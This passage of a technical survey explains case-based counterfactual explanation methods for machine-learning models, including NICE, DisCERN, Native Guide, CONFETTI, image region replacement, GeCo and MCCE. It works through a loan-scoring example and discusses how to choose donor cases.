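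The gain in distance may depend on the set-up too. Warren and colleagues used 20 pairs per query on seven datasets but took no values from neighbouring cases. Their closest counterfactuals had an average relative distance of 0.93, only slightly closer than the pairs already in the data.

### When a stored difference carries over

Keane and Smyth reason that the difference features are solely responsible for the change of class between x and x′, and so should matter for a similar query. If the model assigned the classes and the other features are exactly equal, the difference features must be solely responsible, because the model receives no other information about x and x′. If the classes are recorded outcomes, something else may be responsible. Two applicants with the same recorded details may have got different decisions because of something nobody recorded, or by mistake.

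A tolerance weakens the reasoning further. K and colleagues note that a low tolerance yields few pairs, while a high one lets the match features vary enough to affect the decision. With 20 features and a tolerance of 2% of each feature's range, a pair's 18 match features can add up to 0.36 of total distance, the same as moving one feature across 36% of its range. The new counterfactual keeps the query's own values on all 18, so it loses any help those small differences gave in changing the decision. When too few pairs qualify, K and colleagues leave the least important features out of the comparison, which yields more pairs but lets the omitted features differ by any amount.

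Even an exact pair may not work for another query. Bounhas, Prade and Richard (2022), in *Some recent advances in reasoning based on analogical proportions*, study statements of the form "a is to b as c is to d", which here would be "x is to x′ as p is to p′". They point out that a pair suggests a rule that the change in the difference features changes the class whatever the other features are. Such a rule can have exceptions. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and no debts. A stored pair has two debt-free applicants, one refused with a low income and one approved with a high income. If the query is an applicant with a low income and debts, copying the high income still leaves the loan refused because of the debts.

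*Generalizing Analogical Inference from Boolean to Continuous Domains* (Cunha, Lepage and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier theorem that, for yes/no features, inference by analogy is free of errors exactly when the function is affine. In such a function, changing a given feature either always flips the output or never does. No sensible loan model with more than one relevant feature behaves like this. Suppose income and debts both mattered in an affine model, and an applicant without debts needed a high income to get a loan. An applicant with debts would then get the loan with a low income and be refused with a high one.

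Nearly affine functions can lead to errors on more training sets than a 2018 result allowed. It held that if a function differs from an affine one on a share ε of inputs, at most a share 4ε of the possible training sets lead to any error. Cunha and colleagues give a counterexample, a function of four features that outputs 1 only when all four are 1. It differs from a constant function, which is affine, on one input in 16, so at most 25% of the training sets should lead to an error, but at least 42% do. They replace the result with a proven limit on the average error, assuming the examples are evenly spread.

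The theory is more encouraging for the numerical score that many models compute before choosing a class. If it is linear, the same change adds the same amount to every case's score. Suppose a loan needs a score of 0.5 and the stored change raises the score of x from 0.45 to 0.55. The same change would raise a query at 0.42 to 0.52, which is enough, but a query at 0.30 would reach only 0.40. Cunha and colleagues also show that if a function is within δ of a linear one everywhere, a prediction by analogy is off by at most 4δ, since each of the four cases can contribute an error of δ. With δ = 0.01, the query at 0.42 would end up between 0.48 and 0.56, so even a nearly linear score doesn't guarantee success. Smooth functions are close to linear over short distances, so it makes sense to prefer a nearby pair. This reasoning doesn't apply to an ensemble of decision trees, whose score changes in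 jumps.

This reasoning assumes that the query undergoes the same change as x, but Keane and Smyth copy the new value rather than the change. If income goes from $30,000 to $40,000 in the stored pair, a query income of $38,000 rises by only $2,000, and one of $45,000 falls by $5,000. Adding the $10,000 difference would follow the analogy more closely, but it would turn $45,000 into $55,000, which might not be anyone's real income. Step 4 partly makes up for this by trying other real incomes, which may be one reason it adds so much coverage.

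Bounhas and colleagues suggest checking how reliable a pair is before using it. If 50 pairs show the same change in features and the class changes in 40 of them, the rule that this change alters the class has a confidence of 80%. They tested this on predicting classes, not explaining them, with six small datasets of categorical features. Restricting the analogies to reliable pairs raised accuracy on five of the datasets, including from 88% to 97% on one about cars. Accuracy on the sixth was already 100%. When a change alters the class in only some pairs, they also look for a property of the unchanged features that separates those pairs from the rest, such as having no debts in the loan example.

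Keane and Smyth rank pairs only by closeness to the query. This does less harm than it would in a classifier, because their method tests every new case on the model before presenting it. An unreliable pair therefore reduces coverage but can't produce an invalid counterfactual.

Another option is to change the model. K and colleagues trained models under constraints such as that a higher income can never reduce the chance of a loan. A change in a helpful direction then can't make the desired outcome less likely, although it may still be too small to achieve it. With these constraints, the coverage of Keane and Smyth's method rose on loan records but fell on data about wines and about employees leaving a company. K and colleagues suspect they got some of the wine constraints wrong because they lacked expertise in wine.

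Keane and Smyth also suggest that the stored pairs may reflect important relationships among the features, "causal or otherwise". *Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation* (2021), which also reuses pairs, but to create extra training cases for a rare class, defends pairs with few differences by appealing to implicit causal dependencies. Neither argument establishes that the relationships are causal. Chou, Moreira and colleagues reviewed the field in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and concluded that the major counterfactual algorithms give spurious correlations rather than causal relationships. Checking a counterfactual against the model shows only whether the model's decision would change. If drinkers who ate a full meal also tended to drink more slowly, a model might attribute the effect of slower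 drinking to the meal, and a counterfactual that changed only the meal could pass the check and still be bad advice.

### The limit of two features

The limit determines which pairs the method can store, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from category-learning experiments, and the preference for single-feature differences in those experiments may not hold when people know how the features depend on one another. Loan officers know a good deal about how income and debt are related, and most drinkers know something about food and alcohol.

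Other researchers usually justify sparse counterfactuals by the limits of working memory, but Keane and Smyth find the argument from category learning more convincing. K and colleagues cite memory limits as their reason for stopping at three features instead of two. Warren and colleagues cite a user study in which people preferred counterfactuals with two or three changes. Their version of the method can also describe numerical changes in words such as "higher".

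Allowing a third feature to differ would greatly increase the share of cases with a partner in some datasets and barely change it in others. Warren and colleagues counted partners with a categorical difference. In the blood-alcohol data, 27% of cases had such a partner at two differences and 96% at three. In the German credit data, the shares were zero and 0.3%.

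## Choosing which values to copy from one real case

A limit of two changed features leaves some queries without an explanation. Brughmans and colleagues designed NICE for settings where every query needs one. Belgian customs, for example, processes about 9.5 declarations a second, and its officers check many high-risk ones every minute. If a flagged declaration came without an explanation, an officer might wrongly conclude that the model was unsure about it. NICE has no limit on the number of changes and needs no stored pairs. It copies values from one real case in the other class into the query until the decision changes.

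### NICE step by step

NICE works with a trained model that gives each row a score f between −1 and 1, and the score decides between two classes. For a query x, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Make a working row c, identical to x.
2. Find n, the nearest real case that the model puts in the other class and whose recorded outcome matches the model's prediction.
3. List the features on which x and n differ.
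4. For each feature on the list, make a trial row by copying that one value from n into c, and calculate a reward for it.
5. Keep the trial row with the highest reward as the new c, and take its feature off the list.
6. If the model still puts c in the query's class, return to step 4. Otherwise, c is the counterfactual.

Step 2 uses the same mixed-data distance as before. Each numeric feature adds the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range, and each categorical feature adds 1 if the categories differ. A different profession therefore counts as much as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes on record, so the nearest case will tend to share the query's categories and differ from it mostly in numeric features.

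Each round removes one feature from the list. If the class hasn't changed before the last round, that round copies the only remaining difference. The working row is then identical to n, which the model puts in the other class. As long as the data contain at least one correctly classified case of the other class, the loop always finds a valid counterfactual, so coverage is 100%.

The guarantee also holds only if NICE may copy every value. If a bank rules out changes to age, the working row may never become identical to n. With more than two classes, the model can assign a mixture of x and n to a third class. Someone who wants a particular class then has to choose n from that class and keep the loop running until the model assigns the row to it.

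A user can stop NICE at any time and still get an answer, because n is itself a valid counterfactual. The simplest version of NICE returns n. Brughmans and colleagues expect n to remain valid more often than a mixture would if the bank trains a different model on the same data.

The search also takes little computation. If x and n differ in m features, the loop tries at most m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2 rows. For 20 features, that is at most 210 calls to the model.

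### Three rewards and a loan

Each version of the reward starts from g, which measures how far a copied value moves the score away from the query's class:

g = ŷ · (f(c) − f(c⁺))

Here c⁺ is the trial row, and ŷ is the query's predicted class, written as −1 or 1. For a refused applicant ŷ is −1, so g is simply the rise in the score. The three rewards are:

sparsity reward = g

proximity reward = g / (d(x, c⁺) − d(x, c))

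plausibility reward = g · (AE(c) − AE(c⁺))

The sparsity reward is the gain per changed feature, and each trial changes exactly one more feature. The proximity reward is the gain per unit of added distance. In the plausibility reward, AE is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which tends to be higher for unusual rows.

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula and approves those who score above 0:

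score = 0.05 · income − 0.06 · debt + 0.2 · years in job − 2

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and the score is left unscaled to keep the arithmetic simple. An applicant earns $32,000, owes $18,000 and has been in the job for one year, which gives 1.6 − 1.08 + 0.2 − 2 = −1.28. The nearest approved applicant earns $48,000, owes $12,000, has been in the job for four years and scores 0.48. The ranges of the three features are 100, 60 and 40. In the first round, NICE compares three trial rows:

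| Value copied | New score | Rise in score | Added distance | Rise per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $48,000 | −0.48 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 5.0 |
| Debt of $12,000 | −0.92 | 0.36 | 0.100 | 3.6 |
| Four years in the job | −0.68 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 8.0 |

With the sparsity reward, NICE copies the income first. In the second round, copying the lower debt would bring the score to −0.12 and copying the four years in the job would bring it to 0.12, so NICE copies the years and stops. With the proximity reward, it copies the years first and then the income. Both versions give the same advice, to earn $48,000 and have four years in the job, with the debt unchanged. The distance is 0.16 + 0.075 = 0.235, compared with 0.335 for the neighbour.

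A free search can find a closer counterfactual. Time in the job raises the score most per unit of distance, so the search changes only that, from 1 year to 7.4 years, a distance of 6.4/40 = 0.16. This brings the score to 0, and one more day gets the loan. The search doesn't check whether anyone with this income and debt has been in the same job for that long. NICE doesn't check its combination of values either, but the bank did approve someone with the income and time in the job that it uses.

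Copying whole values also makes the advice more demanding than the model requires. For someone with four years in the job and $18,000 of debt, any income above $45,600 would be enough.

As written, the plausibility reward can favour a value that worsens both the score and the reconstruction error. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of two real rows will probably have a higher error than either of them, which makes the difference in brackets negative. A value that raises the score by 0.8 and the error by 0.05 then has a reward of −0.04. One that lowers the score by 0.2 and raises the error by 0.1 has a reward of 0.02, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so NICE would copy the second value. The loop still ends with a valid row, and after tests on 40 datasets Brughmans and colleagues judged that the reward works despite its drawbacks.

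SEDC, an older method that David Martens and Foster Provost first developed for text, chooses features in the same way as NICE's sparsity version but replaces their values with means or most common values. Suppose the average applicant at this bank earns $36,000, owes $16,000 and has three years in the job. That average row scores −0.56. Even if SEDC replaced all three of the refused applicant's values, the model would still refuse the loan, so SEDC would find no counterfactual. A bank that turns down most applicants may well have an average row like this. NICE avoids the problem because it copies values from a row the model has already approved.

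### Finding the smallest set

Each differing feature can keep the query's value or take the neighbour's, so m differing features give 2ᵐ possible rows. In the loan example there are eight, and only two are approved: the row with the neighbour's income and years, and the neighbour itself. NICE therefore found the smallest set of changes here, but it can miss it in other cases because it copies one value at a time and never undoes a change.

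The sparsity version copies as few values as possible when the model adds up separate contributions from each feature, as the loan formula does. It copies the values with the largest contributions first, and no other set of the same size can raise the score more. The proximity version can still move farther than necessary with such a model. Suppose a more lenient bank subtracts 1.42 instead of 2, so the same applicant starts at −0.70. NICE still copies the four years first, because they raise the score most per unit of distance, but the score only reaches −0.10. It then copies the income as well, for a total distance of 0.235. Copying the income alone would have brought the score to 0.10 at a distance of 0.16.

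When features interact, the sparsity version can fail too. Suppose a refused applicant scores −0.9 and the neighbour has a higher income, a guarantor and a permanent contract. The higher income adds 0.3. The guarantor and the contract add 1.0 together but nothing separately. NICE copies the income first because neither of the others raises the score on its own. It then has to copy the guarantor and the contract as well, though those two would have been enough.

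A clean-up step would fix both examples. It would change each copied value back to the query's original and keep that change if the class doesn't change back too. Growing Spheres has a step like this, but NICE as published doesn't. The step wouldn't help if the search had started with the wrong features and needed all of them to change the class.

Several papers from 2026 examine how hard it is to find the smallest change. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known results, most of which assume yes/no features, in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for linear classifiers, single decision trees and models in which each feature can push the decision in only one direction. The problem is NP-hard for neural networks and ensembles of trees, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP, which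 most computer scientists believe is false. Requiring the change to be plausible can make the problem hard even for linear classifiers, at least if a neural network is used to determine what counts as plausible.

Finding an approximate answer is no easier in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues proved that, for Wachter's loss with yes/no features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss within even an exponential factor of the minimum unless P = NP. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour models. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that, for models written as logical formulas, generating an explanation is NP-hard for several types of counterfactual explainer. For some of these types, even checking a proposed explanation is hard.

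*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) helps explain why choosing one feature at a time fails. It studies the probability that a prediction changes when a set of features takes values drawn from the data and the rest keep the query's values. Greedy selection is guaranteed to find a nearly smallest set if adding a feature never lowers this probability and each feature adds less as the set grows. Neither condition holds in general for a single prediction. The guarantor, for instance, adds nothing to the probability alone but adds 1.0 once the contract is in the set. Both conditions hold when the probability is averaged over all the rows in a dataset. A bank can therefore efficiently find a nearly smallest set of features that influence its decisions in general, but has no such guarantee for one applicant.

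The results for yes/no features are relevant to NICE even when the data are continuous, because each differing feature has only two possible values once the neighbour is fixed. But part of the difficulty of the general problem is finding any input with the desired prediction, and NICE starts with one. It also changes at most m times as many features as necessary, since it changes at most m and the smallest set has at least one.

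For ordinary tables, the difficulty is often manageable. With 20 differing features there are over a million sets, but only 1,350 of them have three features or fewer, and a fast model can check those quickly. If any of these sets works, the smallest one that does is the smallest possible for that neighbour. The worst case matters more for long time series and images. Artelt and colleagues suggest settling for a counterfactual with reasonable properties rather than seeking the best one.

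### Setting the order in advance

NICE recalculates its rewards after every copied value, whereas DisCERN, the algorithm in *How close is too close?* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2022), sets the order before copying anything. It uses a feature attribution method to weight each feature by its contribution to the model's decision. It then copies the neighbour's values in descending order of weight until the class changes, so it checks at most m rows.

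One study compared five ways of ordering the features on five datasets about loans, incomes, credit cards, lung cancer and intensive care. The baseline was a random order. A chi-squared test gave one order for each dataset, while LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave a separate order for each query.

Integrated Gradients compares the query with a reference row, called the baseline, and follows the model's gradients along the straight line between them:

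wᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x)

For images, the baseline b is often a row of zeros. Wijekoon and colleagues use the nearest unlike neighbour as the baseline, so a feature with the same value in both cases gets a weight of zero. In the loan example, the sizes of the weights are 0.80 for income, 0.60 for years and 0.36 for debt, which equal the rises in score in the table. DisCERN would therefore copy the same values in the same order as NICE's sparsity version.

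The two methods can copy different values when features interact. Suppose a neural network codes the guarantor and the contract as 0 or 1 and adds their product to the score. Halfway along the line both are 0.5, so each has a gradient of 0.5 there. Each gets an average weight of 0.5, while the income gets only 0.3. DisCERN then copies the guarantor and the contract and stops, while NICE ends up copying all three values. But DisCERN follows a fixed order, which it can't revise when an early change makes a later one unnecessary.

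In the tests, Integrated Gradients led to the fewest changed features, though the changes were often larger. On the cancer data, DisCERN changed about half as many features with this order as with the others, but each moved by 0.72 of its range on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.39. Wijekoon and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may have picked more categorical features, for which any change counts as 1. It had the lowest total change (the number of changes multiplied by their average size) on every dataset except the loans, where the chi-squared order did better. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, however, so tree ensembles would have to use one of the other orders.

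Wijekoon and colleagues also report that NICE found valid counterfactuals for only 82% to 98% of queries, depending on the dataset, while DisCERN found them for all. This is hard to reconcile with NICE's guarantee. The reward function, which they suggest as the cause, affects only the order in which values are copied, not when the loop ends. Having three classes could explain failures on the cancer data, but the other four datasets have two. The most likely explanation is that the test ran NICE differently from the published algorithm.

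DisCERN has an optional step that moves the neighbour closer to the query before copying begins. It tries points on the line between the two and keeps the one nearest the query that still has the neighbour's class. Numerical values then come from that point and categorical ones from the real neighbour, so the method no longer uses only real values. In the loan example, the line crosses the boundary about 73% of the way from the applicant to the neighbour, at an income of about $43,600, a debt of $13,600 and 3.2 years in the job. DisCERN would have to copy all three values, because the point is only just on the approved side. The total distance would be about 0.244, slightly more than the 0.235 for copying two real values. In Wijekoon and colleagues' tests with Integrated Gradients, this step also made each change smaller but increased the number of changed features.

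### Copying a stretch of a time series

A heartbeat recording in a common benchmark has 96 measurements, so a method that could copy any combination of them from another recording would have about 8 × 10²⁸ options. Most would look implausible because changing isolated points produces sudden jumps. *What-If Explanations Over Time* gives the example of an electrocardiogram with an abrupt peak that no doctor would find credible. Copying one unbroken stretch avoids most of these jumps and leaves only 4,656 options.

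*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) introduced Native Guide, which first finds the nearest recording of another class. If the classifier is a suitable neural network, Native Guide then calculates a class activation map, which shows how much each moment contributes to the classification. It copies the short stretch with the greatest weight into the same position in the query. If the class doesn't change, it tries a longer stretch, and in the worst case it copies the whole neighbour. Coverage is therefore complete, for the same reason as in NICE.

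A cardiologist could use the result to see which part of a normal heartbeat would have to change for the model to detect a heart attack. This works best when the evidence is concentrated in one place. If two distant parts of the recording both have to change, the copied stretch must include everything between them. The signal can still jump at either end of the stretch, because the two recordings may have different values there.

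Many recordings have several channels, such as the signals from different sensors on a moving arm. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, extended the approach to these with a method called CONFETTI. It requires a neighbour that the model assigns to the other class with at least a chosen confidence, θ, and returns nothing if there isn't one. It then works as follows:

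1. Use the neighbour's activation map to find its most important stretch, starting with a length of two time steps.
2. Copy that stretch into the query on all channels, and lengthen it until the model's confidence in the new class reaches θ.
3. Within the stretch, use a genetic algorithm to choose which individual values to copy. The algorithm looks for high confidence, few changes and a short distance.
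4. Try shorter and longer stretches to find out how short one can be and still work.

If step 2 copies a stretch of 20 time steps on six channels, it replaces 120 values. Step 3 can then restore any of them, and Paredes Cetina and colleagues prove that the final counterfactual never changes more values than the initial one. Every value still comes from the query or the neighbour, but the copied values no longer have to form an unbroken stretch, which is how Native Guide guarded against isolated jumps.

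In tests on seven datasets with two types of neural network, CONFETTI found a valid counterfactual for every query. With θ at 0.51 and equal weight on confidence and sparsity, it changed about 15% of the values, compared with about 45% for CoMTE, which copies whole channels from the neighbour. Raising θ to 0.95 increased CONFETTI's average confidence from about 0.70 to 0.98, while the share of changed values rose only to 18% or 19%. A bank or hospital that wants a safety margin could therefore have one without changing many more values, at least on data like these.

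The researchers also ran CONFETTI without the activation map, so that the genetic algorithm started with half the series. The number of changed values stayed about the same, but the total size of the changes rose by 36% for one network and 52% for the other, and the method took about a third longer. The map therefore mainly helped the search find smaller changes sooner.

### Copying regions of an image

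When a method copies values from one row of a table to another, income always replaces income. Image regions don't match up by position in this way, because a bird's beak can be at the top left of one photograph and in the middle of another. A method for images therefore has to choose both which region to replace and which region of the other image to put there.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, look for the fewest replacements that give the query image the class of a second image, the distractor. A neural network first turns each image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes part of the picture. The method then copies cells, rather than pixels, from the distractor's grid into the query's, and the later layers of the network classify the edited grid. On a 16 by 16 grid, there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible single replacements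 and about two billion possible pairs.

Like NICE's sparsity version, the method therefore makes one replacement at a time. It tries every possible replacement, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the distractor's class, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Goyal and colleagues also developed a faster version that treats each choice as a set of weights and improves them by gradient descent. On bird photographs, this version found the same solution as the exhaustive search in 80% of cases, and on average it reached 92% of the exhaustive search's probability.

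The explanation shows two highlighted regions. A viewer might learn from them that the model would have classified the bird as a red-faced cormorant instead of a crested auklet if its beak had looked like the one in the other photograph. The edited grid may not correspond to any possible photograph, even though every cell in it comes from a real one.

This search can replace a beak with a piece of wing. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires both regions to show the same part of the object. It also draws on several distractor images. Its explanations matched the same parts 27% more consistently than a competing method's, and its search was about ten times as fast.

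*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) uses similar replacements to explain mistakes. Its method starts with an image that the model has misclassified and 20 that it has classified correctly. It measures each cell's contribution to the prediction by dimming the area around the cell and recording how much the model's output falls (the saliency partition). It then takes the cell with the largest contribution and looks for a replacement among the most influential cells of the 20 other images, favouring one that resembles the original and raises the probability of the correct class. It repeats this process until the model classifies the image correctly.

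This took 5.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 seconds for the method of Goyal and colleagues. Choosing the cell to replace before looking for its replacement saves time because the method doesn't have to test every pair. Zhang and colleagues describe the contributions as approximate Shapley values. A true Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features, whereas this measure removes one area while everything else stays in place. If the head and the wings were each enough to cause the mistake, dimming either one would barely affect the output, and both would look unimportant.

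The method also lacks NICE's guarantee of finding a counterfactual. It mixes cells from several images and prefers replacements that resemble what they replace, so it isn't moving towards one complete image that the model already classifies correctly. If it hasn't succeeded after 100 replacements, Zhang and colleagues stop and count the attempt as a failure.

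## Choosing and sampling the real cases

NICE, DisCERN and Native Guide all copy values from the nearest real case of another class. Other cases could also supply these values, and a bank that picks a different case can give the same applicant different advice.

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) is the simplest baseline because it shows the nearest stored case that the model puts in another class, without copying anything. It was designed for practitioners who want to examine a model with little programming. The tool finds a valid counterfactual for every query as long as such a case exists, but that case may differ from the query in features that nobody can change.

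The distance formula affects which case counts as nearest. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) explain in *counterfactuals*, the paper on their R package, that the What-If Tool divides a numerical difference by the feature's standard deviation. If two cases differ in a categorical feature, it adds the probability that two random cases share a value for that feature. With ten equally common professions that probability is 0.1, so a different profession adds only as much distance as a tenth of a standard deviation of income. The What-If Tool will therefore tend to show an applicant someone with a similar income, perhaps in a different profession. NICE gives a different profession much more weight, so it will tend to start from someone in the same profession.

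### Class and confidence

A bank can choose donors by the model's prediction, the recorded outcome or both. If it uses only the prediction, a complete copy of the donor is certain to be valid, but the model may be wrong about the donor, who may have got the loan and then defaulted. If it uses only the recorded outcome, every donor repaid, but the model might refuse some of them, so even a complete copy could be invalid.

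NICE requires a donor's predicted and actual outcomes to both be the desired one, which leaves fewer donors. If the model approves 1,000 past applicants and 150 of them defaulted, 850 remain. The loss may matter more than these numbers suggest, because models tend to make many of their mistakes near the decision boundary, where the nearest donors usually are.

The bank can also require a minimum predicted probability. The R package by Dandl and colleagues lets the user restrict the What-If method to cases whose predicted probability lies in a chosen range, such as 0.7 to 1. A counterfactual further above the decision threshold is more likely to remain valid if the bank retrains the model, but it also tends to be farther from the query.

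A confident donor doesn't always give a confident counterfactual. The bank in the earlier loan example approves applicants who score above 0:

score = 0.05 · income − 0.06 · debt + 0.2 · years in job − 2

The refused applicant earns $32,000, owes $18,000, has been in the job for one year and scores −1.28. Suppose the bank has three approved applicants on file and runs the sparsity version of NICE with each as the donor.

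| Donor | Income | Debt | Years in job | Donor's score | Donor's distance | Values copied | New score | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | $48,000 | $12,000 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.335 | Income, years | 0.12 | 0.235 |
| Typical | $60,000 | $10,000 | 7 | 1.80 | 0.563 | Income | 0.12 | 0.280 |
| Same debt and years | $70,000 | $18,000 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.380 | Income | 0.62 | 0.380 |

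The typical donor scores 1.80, but the counterfactual built from it scores only 0.12, because NICE stops copying as soon as the decision changes. A bank that wants a margin has to impose it on the finished counterfactual, as CONFETTI does with its confidence threshold.

### Near, borderline and typical donors

In the table, the nearest donor gives the closest counterfactual but changes two features. The typical donor, who resembles the average approved applicant, gives a sparser one because copying that donor's income alone is enough for approval. When a donor is farther away, copying fewer features may be enough, but the applicant would have to make a larger change in each.

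The nearest donor is also the most borderline of the three. Borderline donors show how small a change would have been enough for approval, which is useful to applicants and to anyone who wants to know where the model's decision boundary is. But a small change to the model could turn such a donor's approval into a refusal.

Typical donors fit the target class well, but a row that copies only some of their values loses that fit. An applicant who takes the typical donor's income but keeps $18,000 of debt and one year in the job isn't a typical approved applicant. To keep the fit, a method has to copy most of the donor's row or generate a whole row at once. *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) introduces VCNet, which generates whole rows and aims to make them representative of their predicted class.

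Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, turn the choice between near and ordinary cases into a single number, α. They treat the query and the counterfactual as a pair drawn together from the data's distribution, and α sets how strongly the two are correlated. If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then before anyone asks for a particular class,

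x′ has mean μ + α(x − μ) and covariance (1 − α²)Σ

Suppose incomes average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the query's income is $30,000. With α = 0.8, the draws centre on $34,000 with a standard deviation of $6,000. With α = 0, they are ordinary draws from the data, unaffected by the query, and as α approaches 1 they converge on the query. Asking for the target class then shifts the draws towards that class. This is a full-space method because the values come from a fitted distribution, but a bank that picks donors must also choose how close to the query to sample.

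### How many donors to try

A method that tries several donors can keep the best result. If a bank ranks results by fewest changes and then by shortest distance, trying all three donors in the table leads to the advice to earn $60,000, which the nearest donor alone wouldn't have produced.

Call a donor acceptable if it leads to a counterfactual that meets all the bank's requirements. If a share q of the target-class cases is acceptable, the probability that n independent random draws include at least one is

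P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.05, n = 50 draws succeed about 92% of the time, and 90 draws succeed 99% of the time. For q = 0.01, 50 draws succeed only 39% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 459 draws.

The formula doesn't apply to the 50 nearest donors, because they aren't random draws. They resemble the query and therefore each other, so they may all fail for the same reason. Random donors are more varied but usually farther from the query. As a compromise, a bank could draw at random from the nearest few hundred. Using more donors also means more calls to the model and more customers whose records contribute to explanations.

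Capping the number of copied features makes the explanation sparser but lowers q. With a cap of one, the nearest donor in the table fails because the applicant would still score −0.48 with an income of $48,000, but the other two donors still work. A strict cap therefore requires a larger pool, and the method returns nothing if no donor can meet it.

### Features that cannot change

A method can keep a feature fixed in two simple ways. It can use only donors that share the query's value for that feature, or it can accept any donor and leave the feature unchanged while copying the others.

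Suppose the applicant can't wait to gain more years in the job. Only the third donor in the table has also been in the job for one year, so with filtering, the advice is to earn $70,000. The counterfactual is identical to that donor, so its combination of values is real. With freezing, the nearest donor fails, because that donor's income and debt with only one year in the job give a score of −0.12. The typical donor works, and the applicant needs to earn only $60,000. But there may be no one with that income, $18,000 of debt and one year in the job.

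Filtering shrinks the pool quickly. If a bank has 1,000 donors, half of them women, and their ages are spread evenly over 40 years, about 12 will match a woman's gender and exact age. At q = 0.05, 12 draws include an acceptable donor only 46% of the time. Accepting ages within five years would leave about 137 donors, but the age match would no longer be exact.

Freezing keeps the whole pool, but it can separate values that belong together. A donor aged 60 may have been in the same job for 30 years. If a method copies those 30 years and freezes the query's age at 25, the result is impossible, even though both values come from real cases.

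In *MCCE*, Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021) used large datasets to test filtering against their own method, also called MCCE, which draws 50,000 new rows per query. The filtering baseline kept the training cases that shared the query's fixed features and had the desired prediction, then chose the one with the fewest changes, breaking ties by closeness to the query.

| Dataset | Fixed features | Method | Features changed | Distance from query | Distance from nearby data |
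|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (48,842 people) | Age, sex | Filtered real cases | 3.42 | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| Adult | Age, sex | MCCE | 2.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Give Me Some Credit (150,000 people) | Age | Filtered real cases | 4.61 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Age | MCCE | 3.96 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

New combinations changed fewer features and stayed closer to the original input, while the real cases were closer to the rest of the data. Part of the real cases' advantage is probably automatic, because a real case is its own nearest neighbour. The filtered cases changed surprisingly few features, but the researchers had reduced every categorical feature in Adult to two values, which makes it much more common for two cases to match. They expected filtering to do worse on small datasets or with many fixed features, but they didn't test this with these two datasets.

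### Random subsets and value groups

In *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, Guidotti and Ruggieri vary the donors by running several simple explainers, each with a random sample of the known cases and a random subset of the features that may change. Random forests get varied trees in a similar way. If a sample contains half the cases, the nearest donor is missing half the time, so the explainer has to find another.

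One of the ensemble's three explainers trains a decision tree to imitate the model. It finds the leaves with a different prediction and starts with those whose conditions the query comes closest to meeting. From each leaf it takes the real case nearest to the query, overwrites the fixed features with the query's values and checks the result against the model. The check is necessary because overwriting can undo the change of class and because the tree only imitates the model. The ensemble as a whole is not case-based, because the other two explainers use invented values, one from the middle of each feature's intervals and the other from random points around the query.

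The ensemble then chooses a set S of at most k counterfactuals from everything the explainers found:

choose S to maximize |the union of N(c) for c in S| − λ · Σ d(c, x)

N(c) contains the candidates most similar to c. Two nearly identical counterfactuals have almost the same neighbours, so adding the second hardly enlarges the union but still adds its distance to the penalty. The formula therefore favours varied counterfactuals that are close to the query. All of them are valid, but the ensemble may find fewer than the user asked for.

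GeCo recombines parts of real cases. Schleich and Zhang (2021), in *GeCo*, consider the What-If Tool fast but its explanations poor, because it searches only complete cases. In GeCo, a user puts related features into groups, such as education and income, and the method gives a group only combinations that occur in the data. The user can also write rules, for example that age can only increase, or that a higher degree adds more than four years to a person's age. GeCo then searches as follows:

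1. Start from the query and change one group at a time, trying 20 recorded combinations for each. Common combinations have a higher chance of selection.
2. Keep the best 100 candidates. Any valid candidate ranks above any invalid one, and closer candidates rank higher.
3. Change another group in the remaining candidates, and combine candidates that changed different groups.
4. Stop when the top five are all valid and no new candidate displaces any of them.

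GeCo guarantees that each value and each group's combination of values are real and that the counterfactual obeys the rules, but not that the groups fit together. If profession and income are in different groups, GeCo can give a student a surgeon's income. The user's grouping controls how much of each real case stays intact. With all the features in one group, GeCo would search complete real cases, as the What-If Tool does, and with no groups it would treat every feature separately.

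GeCo draws from the whole database, not only from the target class, so it relies on the ranking to find valid candidates. Favouring common combinations makes the result more plausible, but the search can miss a rare combination that requires a smaller change. If all combinations in a group are equally common and 5% are acceptable, 20 draws include at least one acceptable combination about 64% of the time. For large groups, Schleich and Zhang add a step that draws combinations closer to the query.

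### Drawing from a fitted distribution

MCCE offers a compromise between filtering and freezing. It fits a series of decision trees that predict each changeable feature from the fixed features, the model's decision and the changeable features already drawn. With fixed features F, target class t and changeable features x₁ to x_q, it uses the chain rule of probability:

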